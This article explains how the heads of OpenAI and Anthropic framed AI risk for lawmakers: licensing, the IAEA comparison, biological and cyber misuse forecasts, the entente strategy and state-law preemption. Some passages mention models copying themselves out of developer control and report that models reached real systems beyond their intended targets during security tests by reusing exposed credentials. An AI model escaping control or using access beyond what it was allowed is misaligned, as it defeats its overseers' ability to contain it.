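# How Anthropic and OpenAI leaders frame AI risk for policymakers

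## 2023: Altman asks the Senate for licences and proposes an international authority

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei run two of the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and is its chief executive. The company released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Both men have told governments that the technology they sell could cause a catastrophe, though they have not always meant the same catastrophe or asked for the same response.

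Their warnings concern three kinds of danger. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, for example to make a biological weapon or attack computers. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways that people cannot correct. Concentration of power means AI giving one person, company or state dominance over everyone else. These dangers call for different policies. A government worried about misuse will care who gets access to a model, while one worried about loss of control will want tests before anyone uses it. A rule that leaves only a few closely watched developers might reduce both of these dangers but make the concentration of power worse.

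Framing is the choice of which dangers to put first, how to describe them and which remedy to propose. It matters because officials depend on the companies for information. Developers see what a new model can do months before outsiders do, and they design many of the tests. A chief executive who explains the risks to a committee often also supplies the evidence it will use to judge his proposals.

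Altman got to Congress first. Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee ten weeks later, in July 2023.

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The subcommittee, led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, met two months after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Several senators said Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI industry.

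Altman's written statement was cautious. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) mostly described OpenAI's products and what the company was already doing about privacy, children, factual errors, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs. Near the end, he suggested that the United States consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above some threshold of capability, with incentives to comply. A broad group of experts and organisations would write the safety standards and keep them up to date. He also suggested that policymakers consider how to apply licensing globally, perhaps with some form of intergovernmental oversight.

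The first request could be met by registration, which requires a company to tell the government about a model, or by licensing, which requires it to wait for permission. The written statement also did not propose a new American agency.

Altman went further in his spoken opening remarks, asking for "licensing and testing requirements" and dropping the milder alternative, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) led with his call for government intervention.

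Altman was much vaguer about what the intervention was supposed to prevent. Blumenthal quoted an old line of his, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman then talked about jobs. Marcus pointed out that this did not answer the question, since employment was surely not Altman's worst fear. Altman then said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", that this could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He did not mention extinction or a system escaping human control, so senators could read their existing worries into his answer.

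Altman became specific only when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana pressed the witnesses. Kennedy asked them to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone. What two or three rules would they make? Altman offered three:

1. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". It could also take the licence away.
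2. The government would set safety standards, including specific tests for dangerous capabilities that a model must pass before release. His example was whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", in other words copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

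Altman proposed the same remedy throughout the hearing, but the danger he described changed with the questioner. The example he gave Kennedy is a test for loss of control, though Kennedy had asked mostly about dangerous people. Later, Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities should bring a model under the licensing rules. According to the rush transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman named the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents, which are both closer to misuse than to loss of control. He had also told Hawley that election disinformation was among his greatest concerns.

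When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so much, Altman told her that he wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and not for what current models could do. He didn't make that distinction with Senator Lindsey Graham, agreeing without qualification when Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating" should need a licence.

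Kennedy also asked for the specific tests a model has to pass before release. Altman (2023) replied in writing on 22 June, in *Questions for the Record*, and enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's own account of the model's risks. He gave no fixed list of tests. He explained that OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as refusing a certain percentage of harmful requests, and at other times asked whether its understanding of the risks had settled enough for the company to believe the model was safe. That is reasonable for a young field, but it means OpenAI did not yet fully have the specific tests with a pass mark that the second part of Altman's plan called for.

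Altman made his most careful defence of licensing in the same reply. He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, and noted that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He conceded that nobody had settled how to define these models or how to keep the burden off smaller firms.

### "Governance of superintelligence"

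Six days after the hearing, Altman and two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short essay about AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wrote of the "existential risk" that Altman had left out at the hearing, and compared the technology to nuclear energy and synthetic biology.

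Their plan starts with coordination among the leading developers, which could happen in two ways. Major governments could set up a joint project that takes in many of the existing efforts, or the developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. The second option is in some tension with what Altman said at the hearing. When Hawley asked him about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, Altman answered that audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause of a fixed length. A yearly limit would restrain the pace of development without pausing it, and Altman returned to the subject of pace in 2026.

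"Governance of superintelligence" argued that the world would probably eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, for any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether projects met safety standards, restrict how widely developers deployed their systems and dictate how securely they kept them. Tracking computing power and energy use would help to find these projects.

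They expected to establish the international authority in stages. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what such an agency might one day require. Individual countries could then implement the rules, and the international body would follow. They said it should deal only with existential risk and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

"Governance of superintelligence" described a third element, the technical means to make a superintelligence safe, as an open research question. Inspectors can check compliance with a safety standard only if someone knows what makes a system safe, so the proposed authority depended on science that did not exist.

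Below the threshold, OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects to work without licences or audits. It judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies. It gave no figure for the threshold, which left open who the scheme would cover. Altman had told Ossoff that the easiest measure was compute, the amount of computation that goes into a model, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought would be more accurate, though harder to write. A regulator can estimate compute before training begins, but may learn of a capability only once the model exists.

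### How well does the IAEA comparison hold?

Altman had already raised the IAEA at the hearing, in support of Marcus's call for an international body. He admitted that the idea "sounds naive", but argued that the IAEA was a precedent and that the United States had unusual leverage through the chip supply chain and its power over the companies involved.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is a real precedent for the proposal, but a narrower one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and agree to let the agency check their declarations. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. Many states have also accepted a further protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

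The IAEA cannot enter a country without that country's consent, or punish anyone. National regulators, not the IAEA, license power stations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to open their weapons programmes. Iraq ran a secret enrichment effort while under inspection, and inspectors uncovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

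An authority that could restrict a system's deployment would have powers the IAEA has never had. It would be more like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decides whether a company may build and run a reactor. Graham made that comparison at the hearing. OpenAI's proposal would give an international agency a domestic regulator's power to refuse a licence. No such body exists for nuclear energy, and states that guard their sovereignty over reactors would probably resist giving it up over data centres too.

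Nuclear material is also easier to monitor than a trained AI model. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large industrial plants to produce. Inspectors can weigh the material, and its radiation helps them detect it. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, so it knows what quantity to look for. A trained AI model is a file that someone can steal by copying it, and checking the original doesn't show whether a copy exists. Running the model also takes far less hardware than creating it.

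Defenders of the comparison reply that inspectors should monitor chips rather than software. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors and a great deal of electricity. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Altman had this leverage in mind, and it is the best part of his case. An authority could keep a register of large chip purchases, look for data centres with unexplained power use, and ask their owners what they were training.

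Tracking chips would be a weaker check than nuclear inspection. Scientists, film studios and ordinary businesses use the same chips, so finding them proves little. Tracking also works only while dangerous models need a lot of computing power, and OpenAI undermined its own proposal on this point. To explain why nobody could safely stop superintelligence, Altman and his colleagues wrote that the cost of building it falls each year, that the number of builders is rising fast, and that a ban would require "something like a global surveillance regime". If so, a fixed compute threshold would cover fewer dangerous models each year, and an inspectorate that kept lowering it would begin to resemble the surveillance that OpenAI thought unworkable.

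The senators also saw political obstacles. Durbin observed that government had been involved in nuclear technology from the start, while private companies were building AI. Graham doubted that any scheme would work without China. Altman answered that a world organisation was not necessary, as long as some set of controls had global effect. This was a considerable retreat from the IAEA model, towards American rules that other countries would have to accept to get American technology.

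The comparison supports the claim that governments could still use chip tracking to learn who is attempting the largest training runs, which would be worth knowing. It does not show that an international body could stop one of those runs.

### Licences and the firms already ahead

Altman's plan could protect OpenAI by keeping out competitors that couldn't get a licence, and the new agency could end up serving the firms it supervised, a problem known as regulatory capture. In the Digital Watch transcript, Marcus warned of rules that achieve little except to "keep out the little players". Hawley said that American agencies usually fell under the control of the interests they regulated, and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Montgomery wanted existing agencies to regulate particular uses of AI.

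Altman raised part of this objection himself. Asked about the risks of an agency, he said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that rules only a large company could afford would be a mistake. His threshold was meant to prevent that. It protects university laboratories and small startups, but it does less for a startup that grows, because it would need a licence at about the time it became a serious rival. The cost of compliance may matter little, since anyone who can pay to train a frontier model can probably pay for an audit. A regulator that is slow, or friendly to the leading companies, could harm competition more than the fees.

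Senator Cory Booker pressed Altman on the concentration of power. Altman expected that few companies would have the resources to train the most capable models, and he saw both benefits and dangers in that. One benefit was that the authorities would have fewer developers to watch. He wanted "incredible scrutiny" of those few, and argued that many other businesses could build products on top of their models. That would spread the use of AI more than control over it. His remedy handles concentration of power less well than the other two kinds of danger.

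Blumenthal also warned the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em." Kennedy's earlier exchange with Altman illustrated the point. The senator asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send the names of people who could do it.

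A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported how OpenAI had tried to influence a law that was already being drafted, the EU's AI Act. The article used documents that TIME magazine had obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. The Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including transparency and human oversight. In a seven-page paper of September 2022, OpenAI told officials that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, even if customers could put it to high-risk uses. It asked them to scrap an amendment that might have extended the high-risk category to systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions for a person to review.

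The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the disputed amendment. It gave the makers of "foundation models", large models trained on broad data, a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and then refused when they proposed to make its own safety practices the legal minimum. Altman had told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon took that back.

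OpenAI answered that European policymakers had asked for its views. It said it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and had commented on the draft at the time, which had since changed a great deal. The company said it supported the EU's goal of safe AI, and a spokesperson added that it had favoured the separate category for foundation models.

The documents show the practical value of the exemption. OpenAI supported strict rules for systems that nobody had built and resisted them for products it was already selling. A company that sincerely believed the main danger lay in the future would take that position, but so would one that wanted to postpone the cost of regulation. The documents do not show that OpenAI caused the changes, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction and negotiations continued before the Act became law in 2024. They also do not show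 that Altman plainly contradicted himself, since the paper predated his testimony by eight months and dealt with GPT-3, a weaker model than the ones he wanted to license. By 2025, Altman was among the executives urging a hands-off approach, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a later Senate hearing.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing in an outline for an AI law, which they announced on 8 September 2023. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed version by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The outline's first item is a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, according to the copy in the AGORA policy archive, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Developers would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report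 incidents. The body could audit companies that applied for licences, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against regulatory capture.

The two senators also proposed an agency, tests and audits, but their plan was much broader than Altman's. They named GPT-4 as an example of a model it would cover, although Altman had told Hirono that licensing was not for current capabilities. They also included high-risk uses such as facial recognition. They proposed giving injured people a right to sue, as Hawley had suggested in May, and called for export controls to keep advanced AI models and hardware from China and Russia.

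Altman's testimony may have helped, but others suggested similar ideas. Marcus had asked for an agency at the same hearing. Senator Peter Welch had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before, while still in the House. In June the executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee that the country might need a new body "to license AI software". AGORA lists the framework as proposed but not enacted.

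## 2023 to 2024: Amodei warns of biological misuse and argues for a democratic lead

On 25 July 2023, Amodei told the Judiciary subcommittee that AI might, within two to three years, let many more people carry out a large-scale biological attack. His warning was more definite than the one Altman had given the subcommittee ten weeks before. Amodei testified beside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The previous Friday, seven AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

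Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted AI risks by when he expected them. The short-term ones, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, already existed or soon would. In the medium term, two to three years away, AI could become good enough at science and engineering that people could use it to cause large-scale destruction. The long-term risks would come from increasingly autonomous systems and, at the extreme, might threaten humanity.

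Amodei focused the senators on the medium-term risks because they were both close and severe. Congress already had proposals on the short-term risks. The worst outcome he described was a long-term one, but he thought the long-term risks were too abstract and distant to approach directly, and suggested dealing first with nearer dangers that could "serve as practice for them".

Amodei began his forecast by estimating that the number of chips in a training run was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these estimates gives growth of roughly six- to twentyfold a year, or about thirty to eight thousand times over his forecast period. This calculation measures the inputs to a model, which may be a poor guide to what an untrained person can do with the result.

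### The biosecurity study

Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that a person cannot find through Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could supply that knowledge. Amodei reported that models at the time filled in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two or three years unless developers added safeguards.

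Amodei offered senators a private briefing on the study and said the officials Anthropic had already briefed all found the results "disquieting". In his testimony he described the study only in outline, without giving success rates or describing the tests, so nobody could check the extrapolation from the public record. Even so, Reuters reported that senators of both parties were alarmed, particularly about biological attack.

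The forecast dates were sometimes attached to the wrong risk. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, Blumenthal describes "superhuman AI" that could develop a pandemic virus on its own, and says it is "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei then distinguished the biological risks, which he expected in two to three years, from truly autonomous models, which he expected some time after that, though perhaps not long after.

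He treated loss of control as a real but less urgent risk. He wrote that the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction", but he had signed a public statement that humanity should not neglect them. When Blumenthal asked about AutoGPT, an early attempt to turn chatbots into agents that act on the internet, Amodei saw little danger in it yet and was more worried about where such systems were heading.

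Amodei named cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology alongside biology as areas where people might misuse AI on a large scale, but he presented no research on the first three. Anthropic only suspected that the same problem could arise there.

### Three recommendations

Amodei asked Congress for three kinds of policy:

1. Secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on company servers. This would preserve the American lead and keep the technology from "bad actors". Companies like his own should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards so that nobody could steal their models.
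2. Require new and more powerful models to pass safety tests, both at checkpoints during training and before release. Outside testers and government security experts would take part. National security risks would come first, but the tests could also cover bias, privacy and a system's ability to escape control.
3. Pay for better measurement. Amodei wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets measurement standards, and for a proposed national computing resource for AI researchers.

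The second item is close to what Altman had requested in May, although Amodei wanted the government to approve each model rather than license developers. He suggested that NIST oversee the testing, but told Hawley that he did not mind whether Congress created a new agency or used existing ones, as long as it acted fast. He also wrote that, given how hard AI systems were to control, rigorous standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. He left this point out of his opening remarks.

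Amodei was franker than Altman about the state of the science. He told Blumenthal that without good measurement, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". He expected some models to pass their tests and still turn out to be dangerous, so he supported a power to recall them.

A recall works only if someone still controls the model. Amodei pointed out that a company running a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, change what it will do and cut off users. The company can do none of this once it publishes the model for anyone to download. He thought the risks of the open models of 2023 were fairly limited and did not object to them, but he called the path towards larger ones "very dangerous".

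Amodei put the supply chain first because the other two policies depended on it. He argued that keeping chips from rivals would give the United States "enough breathing room" to impose strict rules on its own companies without losing its lead. He acknowledged a problem with the timetable. A large share of advanced chips passed through Taiwan, and he thought moving production to the United States would take five to seven years, but he expected the biological danger in two or three.

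### Did the biological forecast come true?

Amodei's estimate of two to three years pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of novices in a real laboratory from late June to late August 2025, just as that period began.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a stocked laboratory.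 Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols and no help from other people.

Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Chatbot users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

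Other results also suggested a modest benefit. Chatbot users got further through most of the procedures, even when they did not finish. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that chatbots made success less likely. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

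This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Amodei's forecast, at least for the models of mid-2025. He had warned of what could happen without safeguards, and the researchers had switched off the safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. Even so, the chatbots did not supply all the missing pieces. Some of what the novices lacked was hands-on practice, which a study of written answers would not measure.

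The trial could easily have missed a real difference between the groups in completing the whole sequence, because so few people in either group finished it. It tested beginners working alone for eight weeks, so it provides little evidence about trained biologists or organised groups. Making a virus in a laboratory is also only part of making a weapon. Most importantly, the models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones these students used.

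Anthropic's judgements about its newer models are less reassuring. The company sets a lower risk threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

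These thresholds show officials when Anthropic thinks it needs stronger precautions, but they don't measure how many more people could now build a weapon. A cautious company might apply the lower threshold before it had proof. The thresholds also come from the developer, as the 2023 study did. The forecast seems too early for complete novices using 2025 models, and there isn't enough public evidence to judge it for 2026 models.

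### Evidence on cyberattacks

Misuse is easier to observe in computer security, where attacks are common and victims report them. As late as September 2026, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

Two months later this had changed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers had attacked other people's systems with software meant for testing an organisation's own defences, in which AI agents find and exploit weaknesses. They ran it on cheap open models or bought access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. The agency said that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper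 and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The tools also did not let a typical attacker do anything that was previously out of reach.

The NCSC's account supports Amodei's prediction that AI would widen the set of people who can do serious harm, since lower costs tend to have that effect. The attackers' use of open models also fits what he said about systems that nobody can recall once they are released, although the illegal resellers show that keeping a model on company servers does not fully prevent misuse. But the report does not describe the "large-scale destruction" he associated with the medium term. Incident reports are also an imperfect measure of the trend, because victims may find more AI-assisted attacks once they start looking for them.

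The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December, warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

In September, Martin described another development that does not fit neatly into Amodei's categories. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. The testers had asked the models to hack, but presumably not into those systems. This somewhat resembles the loss of control that Amodei had classed as a long-term risk.

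### The entente strategy

By October 2024 Amodei had expanded his first recommendation to the Senate into a foreign policy. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good that AI could do, in medicine for example. In its section on peace and governance, he expected AI to improve health almost by its nature but saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy or peace. If anything, he thought better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats.

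From this he concluded that democracies must have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to protect themselves and to prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries. His "current guess" at how to do it was an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. It has several steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, scales up AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.
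2. The coalition turns the resulting lead, which might be only temporary, into "robust military superiority".
3. It offers a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries, in exchange for their support in promoting democracy.
4. Its worst adversaries, by now isolated, find themselves better off giving up the contest and accepting the same offer.

If all this worked, Amodei thought it might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep a position like the one they held when the Soviet Union collapsed. He added that achieving this would be very difficult and would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to threaten and when to share.

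The last step is the hardest to believe, because a government that expects to become permanently inferior has a reason to act before that happens, by stealing models, sabotaging data centres or going to war. The strategy is especially vulnerable to an attack on Taiwan. At the 2023 hearing, Hawley asked what a Chinese invasion of the island would do to AI, and Russell answered that if it happened the next day, "we would be in a huge amount of trouble."

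The offer to share would also be difficult to carry out, because a coalition would need to share AI's medicines and economic gains without sharing the capabilities that gave it the lead. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, under which the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. The programme helped to create the IAEA, the precedent Altman favours, but it also spread nuclear knowledge and materials. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

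Amodei's strategy responds to one concentration of power by building another among democracies, which raises the question of who controls the coalition. He hoped that AI would also strengthen democracy within countries by getting uncensored information to citizens and improving public services and courts, though he called these ideas vague and possibly utopian. Bengio had raised a harder case at the Senate hearing, that a country might gain power over superhuman AI and then stop being democratic. He wanted several allied countries to work on the technology so that the others could respond if one went bad. An entente could include that safeguard, but Amodei does not explain in his outline how its members would restrain the strongest of them.

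### Would it feed an arms race?

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, made the best-known attack on the plan in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if the West scales quickly, China will do the same, and both will neglect safety to win. He called this a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark expected companies to build human-level AI before anyone knew how to control it, in which case both sides would lose.

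Tegmark wanted governments to encourage "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that do specific jobs. He also wanted them to hold back general human-level AI until its makers could give numerical safety guarantees, as jet engine makers do. He thought the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest and could then press other countries to follow.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more traditional objection to Amodei's views on China. It criticises him for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which then responds with similar measures.

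Amodei had outlined a reply in his Senate testimony. He argued that if the United States gave up the technology, it would hand the power and the risks to "adversaries who do not share our values". A lead would also leave room for caution, because a country can stop to test its models only if it is well ahead of its rivals. This was the "breathing room" argument. On this view, export controls make the race less dangerous by slowing those rivals.

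The reply is strongest if China would pursue powerful AI whatever the United States did. Russell, who had visited Chinese laboratories a month before the hearing, told the senators he thought Americans had slightly overstated the threat, since the Chinese were mostly building inferior copies of American systems. But he had no doubt that they intended to lead.

The reply also assumes that the leader will use its advantage for safety, but the testimony and the essay describe different uses for the lead. In 2023 Amodei wanted it so that Congress could impose strict tests, even if that meant a slowdown. In the entente strategy, the coalition scales quickly and uses its lead to gain military superiority. It could do some of both, but testing would take time away from getting further ahead. In his section on peace and governance, Amodei does not say how to divide the time, or how the coalition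 would know that its own systems were under control. Tegmark's objection depends on that second point. Amodei agreed with him that people could lose control of advanced AI, but was more hopeful that they would not.

### Altman's version

Altman had made a similar case in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024, less than three months before Amodei's essay. He described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies, which would spread the benefits, and authoritarian AI, which would entrench the power of those who held it. "There is no third option," he wrote. If authoritarian governments took the lead, he expected them to spy on their own citizens, build new cyberweapons and force companies to hand over user data.

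Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) reports that Altman called for an American-led coalition and listed four things it had to get right: security against the theft of models and training data, many more data centres and power plants, a clear policy on export controls and foreign investment, and new international institutions. In an interview with Axios, he said he did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in Washington.

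By the end of 2024, Amodei and Altman both wanted democracies to stay ahead in AI and models to be protected from theft, and both hoped to attract other countries by offering them access to the technology. The dangers Altman emphasised had changed since his Senate testimony in May 2023. He now wrote about who would control AI and hardly at all about whether anyone could control it, and he no longer listed the licensing agency he had proposed to the Senate. He described the IAEA as "just one potential model". Another was ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet addresses and has no power to inspect dangerous technology.

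Amodei and Altman differed most over rivals and chips. Amodei wanted to block or delay adversaries' access to the hardware. Altman asked only for "clarity" about how the government would apply export controls, and wrote more about building data centres, which his company needed. He did not mention military superiority, and he said that global safety norms would require the United States to "engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". Amodei's entente plan was to offer China terms once it had fallen behind. Until 2026, he did not propose talks with Beijing on slowing AI.

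## 2025: competition with China and the dispute over state AI laws

On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. The new administration wanted American dominance in AI and asked the public what to put in an "AI Action Plan". Anthropic and OpenAI replied in March.

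### The March submissions

Anthropic (2025) forecast on 6 March that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. It wanted the government to be able to test any such model, American or foreign, for uses such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic did not consider R1 dangerous, but thought a more capable model released in the same way might be.

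Much of the rest concerned chips and electricity. Anthropic asked the administration to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market. It also wanted to lower the number of advanced chips that many countries could order without a review. The limit was then just under 1,700 chips, worth about $40 million. Anthropic set a target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by then.

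The request for testing was weaker than the one Amodei made in 2023, when he asked Congress to make new models pass safety tests before release. Anthropic now wanted the government to first build the capacity to test models, and to require developers to test their systems "if there is evidence" of critical national security risks. The submission did not mention state AI laws.

OpenAI (2025) replied a week later. Its top request was preemption of state AI laws, meaning that federal law would override or bar state law on the same subject. OpenAI cited a count of 781 AI bills already introduced in state legislatures that year. Under its plan, companies could choose to work with the federal government on testing and security. In return, they would get protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such rules was SB 1047,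 a California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress.

OpenAI mainly argued that any burden state laws imposed would help Chinese companies, because the laws are easier to enforce against American ones. It also cited competition with China to argue that AI companies should be allowed to train on copyrighted work. The reasoning about state laws is sound, but its strength depends on how much the laws would slow companies down, which OpenAI did not estimate when it asked for preemption. It mentioned cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as risks that companies and government could manage together, but did not mention loss of control there. Fortune (2025) observed that Altman had "begged for AI regulation many times", and that his company now wanted protection from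 it.

The companies also disagreed about chip exports. A rule from Biden's last days in office sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy American chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers, move more countries into the top one and remove the caps on how much computing power each could buy. Anthropic wanted to close gaps in the rule. Both aimed to keep advanced technology from China, but OpenAI was more concerned with getting other countries to build on American products.

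The finished plan came out in July. Anthropic welcomed its support for data centres and safety testing but still wanted strict export controls and a transparency standard for developers.

### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to Congress for the first time in two years. The Senate Commerce Committee titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race", and its chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, opened it by attacking European regulation. Executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave also testified.

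Altman told Cruz that American models were the best in the world but that their lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". To keep that lead, he wanted more data centres and power plants, faster permits, American chip factories, foreign researchers and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The day before, he had visited a Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's $500 billion building programme. He wrote in his prepared statement that "infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it". *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) compares the statement with his earlier testimony.

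In 2023 Altman had asked for an agency that would license the most capable models. Now Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America adopted "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process", and Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." Tech Policy Press summarised this as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their systems before release, but Altman was answering a loaded question and rejected only approval by the government. Even so, the licence he had proposed in 2023 is a form of prior approval. Cruz's example of what to avoid was SB 1047, which he called a "California DMV for AI model registration". That bill would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and would have let the state sue them, but it did not require a licence and was less strict than Altman's 2023 plan.

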